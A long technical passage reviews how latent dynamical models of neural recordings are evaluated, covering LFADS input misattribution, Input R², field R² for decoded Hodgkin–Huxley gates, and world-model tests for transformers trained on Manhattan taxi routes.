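Even without ground truth, there was a warning sign in the models' predicted firing rates, which did not separate the stimuli the way their latent states did. In the true network, firing rates and latent states have the same structure. Plotting the predicted rates next to the latent states would therefore have shown that the apparent rate code lay mostly in activity with little effect on the neurons. Cycle-consistency alone might not have revealed the problem, since it would also be 0.92 for the model with two rings if the readout ignored the third coordinate.

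### The same metrics on a decision task

*A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, found State R² and cycle-consistency reliable only for low-dimensional models. Co-smoothing, DSA and Rate R² remained reliable across models. The thesis used the Poisson-clicks task, in which the subject hears random clicks on the left and right and decides which side had more. This is one undergraduate study of one task, and the toolkit's own sweep showed State R² giving sensible results up to 64 dimensions. Still, researchers most need to detect invented activity in large models, so the limitation is worth testing on other tasks.

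The thesis also compared fixed points and timescales, and found that models can fit the data without preserving the true network's timescales. In a decision circuit, the timescale determines how long a click continues to influence the choice, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the dynamics. With 10-millisecond time steps, activity fades with a time constant of about 1 second if the eigenvalue is 0.99, but half a second if it is 0.98. Lowering the eigenvalue from 0.99 to 0.98 therefore changes the next-step prediction by only about 1%, but halves how long the circuit retains evidence.

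## Unknown inputs: correct latent states with the wrong dynamics

All 35 models of the memory circuit received the circuit's true inputs. A researcher with a brain recording rarely knows the inputs, because most of them come from neurons that the electrodes don't record, so the model has to infer them along with the dynamics. The model can then get the latent states right but the dynamics wrong, and neither Rate R² nor State R² can detect this error.

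Take two systems with one latent variable, both starting from z(0) = 1:

System one: dz/dt = −z, with no input

System two: dz/dt = u, with the inferred input u(t) = −exp(−t)

Both give z(t) = exp(−t). If system one is the truth, system two is the model, and they share a readout, then Rate R² and State R² are both 1. But system two has no internal dynamics, and without input it stays wherever it is. To see the difference, add 0.5 to z at t = 1 and leave the input as it was:

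| Time | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| 1, just before the push | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 1, just after the push | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.518 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.502 |

System one returns to zero, while system two keeps the extra 0.5. In the toolkit, Versteeg and colleagues call this error dynamical misattribution, in which the model attributes to inputs activity that internal dynamics caused, or the reverse.

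Recording more trials doesn't help if the model infers a separate input for each one. For a trial that starts from z = 2, it can infer u(t) = −2exp(−t). The two systems also belong to an infinite family, because for any number a, the system dz/dt = −az + u with u(t) = −(1 − a)exp(−t) produces the same trajectory. With a = −1, the internal dynamics are unstable, and a small disturbance to the state would grow without limit.

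One way to choose among them is to prefer small inputs. The squared input, summed over all time, is (1 − a)²/2. This is smallest at a = 1, where the input is zero, which is the right answer here. But if a real input had driven the activity, the same preference would still select a = 1 and wrongly attribute the input's effect to the dynamics.

### The controller and the generator in LFADS

LFADS makes this choice through two recurrent networks. The generator supplies the dynamics, and the controller supplies the inputs. At each time step:

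1. The controller receives an encoded version of the spikes and the generator's latest latent factors, a low-dimensional summary of its state. It can therefore compare the data with what the generator is doing.
2. The controller outputs a mean and a variance for the input, and the model draws û from that Gaussian distribution.
3. The generator computes its next state from its previous state and û, and the readout turns this state into firing rates.

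Sussillo and colleagues justify the design by a notion of surprise, arguing that if a powerful dynamical system can't generate the data by itself, something outside it must have disturbed it. The controller should therefore supply input only when the generator can't produce the data alone.

A penalty enforces this. It equals a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controller's distribution for û and a preset prior. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the prior has mean 0, the penalty for an input with mean μ is βμ²/(2s²). The 2016 experiments used s = 0.32, so the penalty for an input with mean 1 is about 4.9β. With β = 1, that input improves the training objective only if it raises the log-likelihood of the spikes by more than 4.9. With β close to zero, there is almost no penalty, and the controller's inputs can produce dynamics that the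 generator should produce itself.

Sussillo and colleagues also penalized large weights in the generator to keep its dynamics simple. This second penalty has the opposite effect from the first, because it favors inferred inputs over complicated dynamics. The balance between the two therefore affects how much of the activity the model attributes to inputs. Sussillo and colleagues call the general problem of separating dynamics from inputs "ill-posed".

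They tested LFADS on simulated chaotic networks of 50 units, giving each network one strong pulse per trial at a random time. In most trials, the inferred input peaked close to the true pulse. But in the more strongly chaotic network, LFADS also used the inferred input to shape activity when no pulse was present. When they fitted LFADS to networks that never received any input, it still inferred inputs about as strong as those in the pulse-free stretches of the other networks. An inferred input is therefore weak evidence of a real one unless it is much stronger than this background level.

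### Input R²

When the true inputs are known, Input R² grades the inferred ones. The analyst fits an affine map from all the inferred inputs to each true input uᵢ and takes the variance-weighted average:

Input R² = Σᵢ Var(uᵢ) R²(uᵢ, Cû + d)ᵢ / Σᵢ Var(uᵢ)

The map corrects for a change of scale or sign, and should, because the generator can compensate for either, but it does not correct for a delay. If a pulse lasts one time bin and the model infers it one bin late, the score is close to zero.

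Input R² can reveal when a controller maintains a memory instead of the learned dynamics doing so. Suppose a one-bit flip-flop receives pulses of +1 or −1, in random order, in 2% of time bins. Its stored memory is always +1 or −1, and the inferred input equals that memory. The covariance between the memory and the pulses is 0.02, the pulses have variance 0.02, and the memory has variance 1. Input R² is therefore 0.02²/(0.02 × 1) = 0.02.

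A good model may also score well below 1. About half of those pulses are redundant because they repeat the sign the circuit already stores. If redundant pulses did not affect the neurons' activity, no model could infer them, and a model that inferred all the others perfectly would score 0.5. Versteeg and colleagues therefore also plotted the inferred inputs next to the "effective" ones, the pulses that should flip a bit.

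Input R² is undefined when the true input is constant, as in system one. It also doesn't penalize spurious extra inputs, so a controller with spare channels could output both the pulses and the stored memory and still score 1. The toolkit experiments reduce this risk by assuming the number of true inputs is known, but for a brain area it usually isn't.

### Sweeping the penalty on the flip-flop task

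Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS models to spikes from the three-bit memory circuit without giving them the inputs, and varied the weight of the input penalty. Their prior on the inputs was a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which suits rare, strong pulses. Under this distribution, an input ten times the prior's scale adds about 9 more to the unweighted penalty than an input of zero does, compared with 50 more under a Gaussian.

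Many models with high co-smoothing and cycle-consistency had extremely poor Input R². Raising the penalty improved Input R² until it became so strong that the models underfit. In some models the inferred inputs resembled the effective pulses, and in others they resembled the network's state, as in the 0.02 example.

The researchers then compared two models, one with good inferred inputs and one with bad ones, whose latent trajectories were both almost identical to the true ones. They held each generator's inputs constant and searched for fixed points. The model with good inputs had the expected cube of fixed points. The model with bad inputs, which had a low penalty, had no fixed points at the corners and no unstable ones anywhere.

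A simple generator shows how a model can track a memory that it can't store:

dz/dt = 10(û − z)

If the controller sets û to the bit the circuit is holding, z quickly moves there and stays. If û is zero, z decays to zero, the system's only resting point. The model retains the bit only because the controller keeps reading it from the spikes. Co-smoothing doesn't detect this, because at test time the controller still receives spikes from the held-in neurons throughout the trial. Cycle-consistency doesn't detect it either, because the readout can reflect every latent dimension faithfully regardless of what moved the state.

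A high State R² would be accurate here because the low-penalty model has nearly the right latent state, unlike the models in the phase-code example, whose latent states contained a small but misleading extra feature. The low-penalty model's errors are in the inputs and the dynamics, which State R² doesn't measure.

Training a model to forecast can help counter this problem, because the model can't use spikes it hasn't yet seen to correct the generator's predictions. *BRAID* (2025) includes forecasting in its training objective and uses measured inputs, such as sensory stimuli, instead of a controller. Using measured inputs works only to the extent that the measurements cover what reaches the circuit.

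### When the inputs are known but carry the answer

Knowing the inputs does not always solve the problem. In the toolkit's arm-reaching task, a network moves a simulated two-joint arm with six muscles to random targets and corrects for occasional bumps to the hand. The network receives the muscles' lengths and velocities, the hand's position, the target's position and a starting signal. Versteeg and colleagues gave the fitted models all these inputs in both training and testing.

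Even the linear model that had failed on the flip-flop then seemed to match the true latent states. Versteeg and colleagues call this success "deceptive" because the inputs could have supplied much of the structure. They add that the network's own dynamics are relatively simple but hard to tell apart from the arm's.

This is difficult because the arm's movements depend on the network's commands, so the input partly reflects the latent state. In the extreme case, u = −z. The model dz/dt = −az + bu then becomes dz/dt = −(a + b)z, so the data determine only the sum a + b. If the sum is 1, the activity could come entirely from internal dynamics (a = 1), entirely from input (b = 1), or from any mix of the two, even though the analyst has measured u exactly.

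An independent disturbance p(t) removes the ambiguity. With u = −z + p, the equation becomes dz/dt = −(a + b)z + bp, and b can be estimated from the response to p. The bumps to the arm could in principle do this, but they are intermittent, and a model can fit most of the recording without using them. Versteeg and colleagues consider this task arguably the closest of their first four to a real experiment, since brain circuits also receive inputs that depend on their own outputs.

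*InputDSA* tries to compare systems' internal dynamics separately from the effects of their inputs. It fits a linear rule, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, to an expanded version of each system's activity, then compares the matrices A (internal dynamics) and B (effect of input). Its first test used four types of simulated system, one for each combination of two A matrices and two B matrices. The method used only two of each system's 20 dimensions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, it scored 0.94 for grouping the systems by A and 0.83 for grouping them by B. A version of DSA that ignored the inputs scored 0.6 for A.

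The method needs inputs, but they can be approximate. On networks trained to reach, replacing the true inputs with related signals, such as the network's own output, barely changed the comparison of internal dynamics. Random numbers also worked well, which suggests that this comparison hardly depended on the inputs, so it provides limited support for using approximate ones. According to the paper, separating the internal dynamics from the effect of the input can become intractable when the input is a linear function of the state, such as u = −z.

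### Choosing the penalty for a brain recording

Unlike Rate R² and State R², Input R² has no substitute that works on a real recording. Versteeg and colleagues also warn that penalties suited to the flip-flop data are unlikely to work on data with different properties. The prior has to change too. The flip-flop experiment used a prior that favored sparse inputs, while *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from many brain regions, runs LFADS with one that favors smooth inputs. *BrainWideBench* also tunes the penalty weights separately for each recording session and task. This is sensible for prediction, but the division between inputs and dynamics can then shift between sessions for reasons unrelated to the brain.

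Automatic tuning can also cause misattribution. *BAND* (Kudryashova, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2025) modeled recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys that reached for one of eight targets. In some trials, a force pushed the hand sideways. The BAND model adds a term to LFADS that rewards accurate prediction of hand velocity. When an automatic search chose the weights, the weight on the input penalty fell to about 10⁻⁷ for both LFADS and BAND. At that weight, the input that had a penalty of 4.9 in the earlier example has a penalty of about 0.0000005. The model came to rely on the controller so heavily that it could not predict even the planned reach without it.

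They fixed the weight at 1 and restricted the inputs to each part of the model. The encoder for the initial state received only activity from before the movement, and the controller received only later activity, with no access to future spikes. After training, they removed the controller and ran the generator alone. The fit to the spikes fell by only 0.03 bits per spike, but the R² for hand velocity dropped from 91% to 71%. The generator still predicted the direction of the reach, but not the timing of the corrections.

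Researchers can run this removal test on real recordings, and it would have exposed system two because z would have stayed at 1. But the test measures how much the model depends on its inputs, not whether the brain does. The restrictions also partly determine the result, because anything that the activity before the movement could not predict had to enter through the controller, even if it arose inside the motor cortex.

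Timing is better evidence that these inputs were real. The latent state was strongly related to the hand's velocity 90 milliseconds earlier, which is about how long sensory signals take to reach the cortex, and removing the controller almost eliminated that relationship. Standard LFADS missed most of these corrections because they barely affect the spikes. The controller can therefore infer false inputs when the penalty is weak and miss small real ones when it is strong.

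### Recording from several areas

Versteeg and colleagues expect multi-area recordings and perturbations to be essential for resolving the ambiguity. Recording a second area can turn some unknown inputs into partly observed ones. *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations* (Liu, Sacks and Golub, 2025) extends LFADS this way. Each area has its own generator, which receives messages from the other recorded areas and inferred inputs from unrecorded ones. The messages must come from the sending area's predicted firing rates, which ties them to data. The penalty on inferred inputs is ten times the penalty on messages, so the model infers an outside source only when the recorded areas can't supply the signal.

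One simulation shows that supplying known inputs can make a model worse at identifying which areas of a network communicate. Each area received its own stimulus, plus a delayed copy of another area's stimulus through a connection between them. Models that received all the stimuli as inputs to every area made little use of the connections, because they could take the signals directly from the stimuli. One such model reconstructed the activity more accurately than the established methods but misidentified which areas communicated. The version that inferred its inputs recovered the communication accurately.

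The ten-to-one ratio is still an assumption. If an unrecorded area drives two recorded ones, and its signal reaches one slightly earlier, the model may infer a message from the first to the second. Liu and colleagues note that knowledge of the anatomy could justify a different ratio. They also tested the model on mouse recordings in which light silenced part of the motor cortex. It predicted the effects on other areas, although it had not been trained on those trials.

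Such perturbations can supply information that passive recordings lack. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) gives a minimal example with simulated systems that each have two stable states and differ only in how strongly they respond to input. Without input, their trajectories have exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data recorded under that condition could distinguish them.

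## The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron: recovered states, wrong rates of change

A model that has to infer its inputs can match the hidden states and still get the dynamics wrong. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) found a similar problem in models given the exact inputs. They simulated a single neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, so they could compare a model's rates of change with the true ones point by point.

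### Voltage and three hidden gates

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952 to explain how the giant axon of the squid produces a spike. Sodium and potassium ions cross the axon's membrane through channels. In the model, each channel has several gates, and ions pass only when all of them are open. Three hidden variables, n, m and h, give the share of open gates of each type. A potassium channel has four n gates, so if half of the n gates are open, one potassium channel in 16 conducts. A sodium channel has three m gates and one h gate. When the voltage rises, the m gates open and the h gate closes.

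C dV/dt = I − I_ion

I_ion = 120m³h(V − 50) + 36n⁴(V + 77) + 0.3(V + 54.4)

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τₓ(V), where x is n, m or h

Here V is the voltage across the membrane in millivolts, I is the current the experimenter injects, and C is the membrane's capacitance. The last term of the second line is a constant leak. Each gate variable x relaxes toward an equilibrium x∞ with a time constant τₓ, and both x∞ and τₓ depend on the voltage. At constant voltage, the distance from equilibrium shrinks to 37% of its previous value every τₓ milliseconds.

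The equilibrium and the time constant are separate properties. The University of St Andrews' *Building Equations to Produce an Action Potential* gives an example in which shut gates open 9 times per second on average and open gates shut once per second, so 90% of the gates are open in the long run. If the rates are 90 and 10 per second instead, the long-run share is still 90%, but the time constant, which is 1 divided by the sum of the rates, falls from 0.1 seconds to 0.01 seconds.

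At the resting voltage, Hodgkin and Huxley's formulas give time constants of about 0.24 milliseconds for m, 5.5 for n and 8.5 for h. These differences shape the spike. According to EPFL's textbook chapter *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, a rise in voltage quickly opens the m gates, and the sodium that flows in raises the voltage further. The slower h gates then shut off the sodium current while potassium flows out and brings the voltage down.

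In current clamp, experimenters choose the current injected into the neuron and record its voltage. In voltage clamp, a feedback circuit holds the voltage at a chosen level, and they record the current through the channels. George Marmont began to develop such a circuit just after the Second World War, according to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, and Hodgkin and Huxley used the technique to work out their equations. The gates follow the same rules in both modes, but in voltage clamp they can't affect the voltage.

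### Training without the gates

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 trajectories with fixed parameters and used 2,080 of them for training. They used eight types of stimulus protocol. Three were current-clamp, such as steps and frequency sweeps, and five were voltage-clamp, such as sequences of several voltage levels. The models received 15 milliseconds of current and voltage, along with the future command, and had to predict the response over the next 20 milliseconds. The researchers stored the gate values separately and did not use them to train or choose models.

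The main model has K latent variables between 0 and 1. Each relaxes toward a learned equilibrium with a learned time constant, and the predicted current is a sum of terms shaped like those in the second equation. The model is therefore given much of the physics, but not the number of gates, the exponents or the voltage dependence. With three latent variables and two current terms, it could in principle reproduce the true equations almost exactly. If it learned a wrong rule, structural underfitting would not be the cause, unlike with the linear model on the flip-flop.

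After training, the researchers froze each model and fitted a decoder, which they call a chart, to predict n, m and h from the latent state and voltage. The chart was usually a cubic polynomial with a penalty on large weights. It maps in the opposite direction from State R², so latent activity with no counterpart in the true system does not lower the chart's score.

### The four tests

1. **Response prediction.** The model predicts the voltage or current without seeing any of the future responses.
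2. **Gate decoding.** The chart estimates the gates on new trajectories from the eight training protocols.
3. **Transfer.** The same chart, without refitting, estimates the gates under four new protocols, such as voltage ramps and currents made of five sine waves.
4. **Rate of change.** The researchers work out how fast the decoded gates change according to the model, and compare this with the true equations.

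The fourth test uses the chain rule. If the chart is m̂ = r(z, V), then

dm̂/dt = (∂r/∂z) dz/dt + (∂r/∂V) dV/dt

Suppose the chart is m̂ = 0.5z + 0.01V, the model's z is rising by 0.4 per millisecond, and the voltage is rising by 10 millivolts per millisecond. The decoded gate then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.3 per millisecond. Zang and colleagues call the result the transported field, and its R² against the true rate of change is the field R². (It has nothing to do with Rate R², which concerns firing rates.)

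Decoded values can be accurate even when their rates of change are wrong, because two curves can stay close together and have quite different slopes. Adding 0.01 sin(100t) to a curve moves it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 1. The Lorenz models of Park and colleagues had a related problem, in that their vector field was accurate but its derivatives were wrong.

### Prediction and decoding

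The average prediction error, measured in standard deviations of the response, fell from 0.632 with one latent dimension to 0.455 with three. Its spread across five random starts fell from 0.091 to 0.0004. Three is the true number of gates, and the researchers found it without using gate data. The error kept falling slowly, to 0.395 with six dimensions, so a modeler who picked the lowest error would have chosen more than three.

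These averages combine two clamp modes with very different errors. At K = 3 the error was 0.154 in voltage clamp but 0.755 in current clamp, where the model got the number of spikes right in only 32% of test windows. Wrong dynamics in current clamp could therefore be due to the poor fit. That explanation is much less plausible in voltage clamp, which supplies the main evidence below.

On the training protocols, the charts decoded the gates with an average R² of 0.995 at K = 3. New protocols were much harder:

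| Latent dimensions | Gate R² under new protocols |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.601 |
| 5 | 0.806 |
| 6 | 0.841 |

The extra dimensions helped the chart transfer, but three principal components still held at least 95% of the latent variance in 13 of the 15 models with more than three dimensions. The recent current and voltage predicted much of the activity in the extra dimensions, so these dimensions seem to have made the same information easier to decode.

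High decoding scores on familiar protocols are weak evidence that a model has recovered the hidden state. In one comparison, a model with a single latent variable scored 0.937. One latent variable and the voltage can't encode three independent gates, but under a limited set of stimuli the gates are correlated with each other and with the voltage, and a flexible decoder can use those correlations to estimate the gates.

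### Voltage clamp: right values, wrong rates

The clearest comparison uses 39,616 test points in voltage clamp at which the commanded voltage was constant. Zang and colleagues computed all the scores for m on these same points:

| Latent dimensions | m from voltage alone | m from latent state alone | m from both | Field R² for m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.650 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
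| 6 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The low average at K = 6 is uncertain because the standard deviation across the five models is 0.337. But even the best average, 0.303, is far below the 0.994 for the values themselves.

Voltage alone predicts m so well because m adjusts quickly to voltage changes. If the voltage is held constant, m covers more than 99% of the distance to its equilibrium value, m∞(V), within five time constants, or about 1.2 milliseconds at the resting voltage. For most of a voltage step, m is therefore very nearly m∞(V), which a decoder can compute from the voltage without any latent state.

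While the voltage is constant, such a decoder's output is constant too, so its implied rate of change is zero and its field R² cannot be above zero. It would still score 0.976 on the values of m. The real charts do use the latent state, but their behavior when the command jumps suggests that they also rely heavily on voltage. Changing the voltage with the latent state fixed moved the decoded m by a median of 0.21 to 0.25, while the true m changed by a median of 0.027 in the first time step after a jump. A real gate variable can't jump because it relaxes toward its new equilibrium.

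At K = 3 the field R² was higher for the slower gates, at 0.897 for n and 0.740 for h. When the researchers split the test points into quarters by the time constant of m, the decoded values were equally good in every quarter (0.991 or 0.992), but the rates of change were not. Where the time constant was below about 0.16 milliseconds, the model's rate had almost no correlation with the true one. Above that, the correlation was about 0.75, but the model's rates were still too small.

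### Checking the decoder

The fourth test scores a model and its chart together, so a low field R² could result from a poor chart. To check the procedure, Zang and colleagues replaced the latent state with transformed versions of the true gates and fitted the same type of chart. The field R² for m was 0.995 when they mixed the gates with a known affine map and 0.970 when they used a smooth, invertible nonlinear map. The test can therefore give the right dynamics a high score even in unfamiliar coordinates.

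These controls have two limits. For n, the nonlinear control reached only 0.747, below the trained K = 3 model's 0.897, so the procedure is less dependable for that gate. Both controls also decoded the values of m almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.9999. We therefore can't use them to estimate the field R² to expect from a decoder that is right about the dynamics but leaves 0.8% of the variance of m unexplained.

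The charts were fitted to values, so another chart might get both the values and the rates right. For one K = 5 model, adding the rate error to the chart's training objective lowered that error from 1.31 to 0.96 times the size of the true rates, but gate R² fell from 0.909 to 0.869. Predicting no change at all would give a rate error of 1, only slightly worse than the new chart's. Using larger neural networks as charts didn't consistently close the gap, and neither did retraining on data with time steps half as long.

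Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, go further and fit the coordinate change to the vector fields alone. They carry one system's rates of change into the other's coordinates by the same chain rule, then train the map until the two sets of vectors point the same way. This needs no matched trajectories, so it can also cover states that never appear in a recording. By default, however, it ignores speed, which a comparison of time constants has to include. If all three gates relaxed five times too slowly at every voltage, the vectors would still point the right way and the alignment would be perfect.

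In the true equations, the rate of change of m depends only on m and the voltage. Zang and colleagues predicted the model's rate from its decoded m and the voltage, and found that adding the full latent state raised the R² by 0.15 to 0.16. In the disguised-gate controls, the same addition raised it by at most 0.024 when the first prediction was good. Unlike the true m, the decoded m therefore does not follow its own first-order rule.

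### Other model types

The gap is not peculiar to the physics-based model. Zang and colleagues also tested a GRU, a Latent ODE (a neural ODE that starts from an encoded state) and S4D, a sequence model built from many simple linear systems. The GRU and S4D have no continuous rate of change, so the researchers estimated one from the difference between successive latent states:

| Model | Latent dimensions | R² for the value of m | Field R² for m |
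|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 3 | 0.992 | 0.269 |
| S4D | 5 | 0.993 | 0.406 |
| GRU | 5 | 0.991 | 0.205 |
| Latent ODE | 2 | 0.983 | 0.060 |

S4D was the best predictor of the four and had the best field R², but its rates of change rose by only 0.41 for each unit increase in the true rates. Using the exact derivative gives 0.068 for the Latent ODE instead of 0.060. That model had only two latent dimensions, so its result is weak evidence about neural ODEs with enough dimensions for three gates. Under new protocols, S4D fell to 0.195 and the physics-based model to 0.058, although both still decoded the values of m at 0.97 or better.

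Gate decoding can reveal little about a missing input. Two equation-discovery models were compared, one with the experimenter's command in its learned equations and one without it. Under new protocols, they decoded the gates almost equally well, at 0.735 and 0.740. But in voltage clamp, the R² for their latent rates of change was 0.628 with the command and −0.124 without it.

### Splitting the rate error in two

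The form of the gate equation allows an exact account of where the error comes from. Write x for the true gate, x̂ for the decoded one, e = x̂ − x for the state error, and f for the true rule. Let v̂ be the rate of change that the model implies. Adding and subtracting f(x̂) gives

v̂ − f(x) = [v̂ − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)]

Both terms in the second bracket have the same voltage, so x∞ cancels:

f(x̂) − f(x) = (x∞ − x̂)/τ − (x∞ − x)/τ = −e/τ

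The first bracket is the residual, the difference between the model's rate and the rate the true rule would give at the decoded state. The second is the state error divided by the time constant. A state error of 0.01 contributes 0.1 per millisecond to the rate error if the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, but only 0.002 if it is 5 milliseconds. The same state error therefore adds much more to the rate error for m than for n.

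The two parts can cancel. Suppose m has settled at 0.50 with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, and the decoder gives a constant 0.51. The model's rate of change is then zero, which is correct. But the true rule would move a gate at 0.51 back toward 0.50 at 0.1 per millisecond, so the residual is +0.1, the state-error term is −0.1, and their sum is zero.

They can also reinforce each other. If the decoded value were falling by 0.2 per millisecond, twice as fast as the true rule requires at 0.51, the residual would be −0.1 and the total error −0.2. The state error is 0.01 in both cases, so the state score is the same for both.

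Zang and colleagues found large differences of this kind between trained models. They trained models with two and five current terms on the same objective, five times each, and fitted two charts per run. They then compared the fits on points more than 2 milliseconds from any jump in the command. The R² for the values of m was above 0.999 in every fit. Six of the ten fits with two terms had a rate error more than half the size of the true rates. None of the fits with five terms did, and their average rate error was 0.24. Some fits therefore got the rates of change roughly right on these easier points, but the state score could not be used to tell which.

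Field R² depends on how large the state error is compared with the gate's distance from equilibrium. Division by a short time constant can't fully explain a low R², because it enlarges the true rate and the error by the same factor. If m is 0.02 from equilibrium, a state error of 0.01 causes a rate error half the size of the true rate, whatever the time constant. A fast gate is usually close to equilibrium, so even a small state error can cause a large relative error in its rate.

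A rough calculation suggests how much this explains. Voltage alone leaves 2.4% of the variance of m unexplained, roughly the part due to m being away from equilibrium. The K = 3 charts leave 0.8%, a third of that. If the time constant were the same everywhere and the residual were zero, the field R² would be about 0.67. The observed value, 0.271, is much lower. Points with very short time constants count for more, which could explain some of the difference, and the model's rule could explain the rest.

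The published evidence doesn't settle how much of the error comes from each term. In a separate evaluation of the K = 3 models, the state-error term was 0.678 times the size of the true rates and the residual only 0.213 times, which suggests that most of the error comes from small errors in the decoded values. Another test started from the decoded state, moved it one step of 0.1 milliseconds by the true rule, and compared the change with the model's own. This removes the state-error term, yet the R² for m was only 0.140 for the physics-based model and 0.335 for S4D. However, a steady offset like the one at 0.51 also lowers the score on this test, even though it doesn't affect the model's actual rate of change. It is therefore safer to conclude that the decoded m changes at the wrong rate than that the network has learned a wrong law for it.

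### What the inputs decode by themselves

Voltage alone gives a state R² of 0.976, so a score above 0.99 does not by itself show near-perfect recovery. On a scale where this baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the K = 3 result is (0.992 − 0.976)/(1 − 0.976), or about 0.67. The latent state does add information, but the raw R² also includes what the experimenter already knew from the voltage.

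The baseline matters even more in current clamp, where the model must predict the voltage. At K = 3, the charts decoded m with an R² of 0.894 when given the measured voltage, 0.410 when given the model's predicted voltage, and 0.045 when given the latent state alone. Only the last two scores reflect information available to the model during a free prediction. At K = 6, those two scores were 0.569 and 0.527, still far below the 0.926 with measured voltage.

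Any study that supplies known inputs to a decoder should therefore report how well the same type of decoder recovers the hidden state from those inputs alone, on the same test points.

### When wrong dynamics matter

The gates' rates of change may not matter to someone who only wants to estimate the gates during a recording, but they matter for forecasting once the observations stop. Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-iLaD*, tested this on videos of a simulated pendulum whose physical parameters, such as damping, varied between recordings. With the whole video available, one comparison method recovered the hidden state with a correlation of 0.98, but its parameter estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the true values. Its reconstruction error was 0.378, close to the 0.358 of their own method. When both methods had to forecast from the first few frames, the comparison method's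 error was 12.6 and theirs was 0.356.

Ye and colleagues compared against their own version of a method from *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024). The two methods compared also differ in other ways, so the parameters may not explain the entire gap. In Hızlı and colleagues' setting, unknown disturbances also push the state at each step, so even a perfect record of the states leaves the same ambiguity as unknown inputs do. Their theorem for recovering the rule needs assumptions about the disturbances beyond those that suffice for recovering the states.

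More prior knowledge can also close the gap. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model that starts with most of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and learns the gating of one unknown channel. From a single simulated voltage trace, it recovered both the equilibrium and the time constant of the missing gates as functions of voltage. Trained on an injected current of 15 picoamperes, it also predicted the voltage correctly for currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes.

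Zang and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the models and charts they tested, on one simulated neuron with fixed parameters. They did not test recordings from real neurons, where nobody could compute the field R² because the true gates are unobserved. They suggest designing stimuli that separate the hidden states better and checking that a decoded gate does not jump when the command does. This check needs only the fitted model and the chart, but fitting the chart requires known gate values.

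## Transformers trained on routes and orbits

Zang and colleagues accurately decoded a neuron's gates from their models, but the decoded gates changed at the wrong rates. Decoding is also the usual way to look for hidden states in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words or turns on a route, and predicts the next one. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations play the role of ẑ, but a transformer doesn't have to compress the past into them, because it has access to every earlier token.

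### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence lists an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as N or SW. The true state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

The pickup and dropoff points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes between them. They made one dataset of shortest paths, one of shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and one of random walks. They trained separate transformers on each dataset.

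The next-token test measures how often the model's top prediction is a legal move. All three models scored 1.00 after rounding, but a model can pass this test without tracking the state. For example, in a game where players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

### Linear probes and State R²

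Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the current intersection from the last layer's activations. The probe was right 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for a probe on an untrained transformer.

A probe predicts the true state from the model's latent state, the reverse of State R², so it can detect missing information but not invented features. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the decoded information.

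State R² can also be computed for a category such as an intersection, by giving each intersection its own column of zeros and ones. The best prediction of the activations is their average at that intersection. Suppose there are two equally common intersections and two activations, one that is +1 or −1 depending on the intersection, and another that is +2 or −2 equally often at each intersection, depending on how the taxi got there. A probe can always identify the intersection from the first activation, but State R² is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A low value is weaker evidence against a transformer than against a latent dynamical model, because the transformer's activations may contain useful information that isn't part of the street map, such as the number of turns so far.

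Comparison with an untrained network is important for other analyses as well as probes. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tested small transformers on sequences from four-state hidden Markov models. When the observations made the states easy to identify, an analysis of the activations recovered the transition structure about as well from an untrained network as from trained ones.

State R² gives little weight to low-variance features, but they can matter as much as high-variance ones. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on networks that learned to report two features of their input. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four binary inputs was odd. The networks got both right on new data, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.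 The regressions behind these percentages predict activations from features, as State R² does.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* cites Lampinen and colleagues for the claim that reconstruction metrics poorly reflect dynamics. But the networks Lampinen and colleagues studied classified fixed inputs and had no dynamics to recover, so their work is better evidence for caution about variance-based alignment scores than for that claim. Probes are less likely to miss a weak signal because a regression can amplify it, though Lampinen and colleagues note that noise or a penalty on large weights brings back the bias toward strong signals.

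### Same place, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues' two other tests need only the model's outputs. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 0.01.

The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the correct route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

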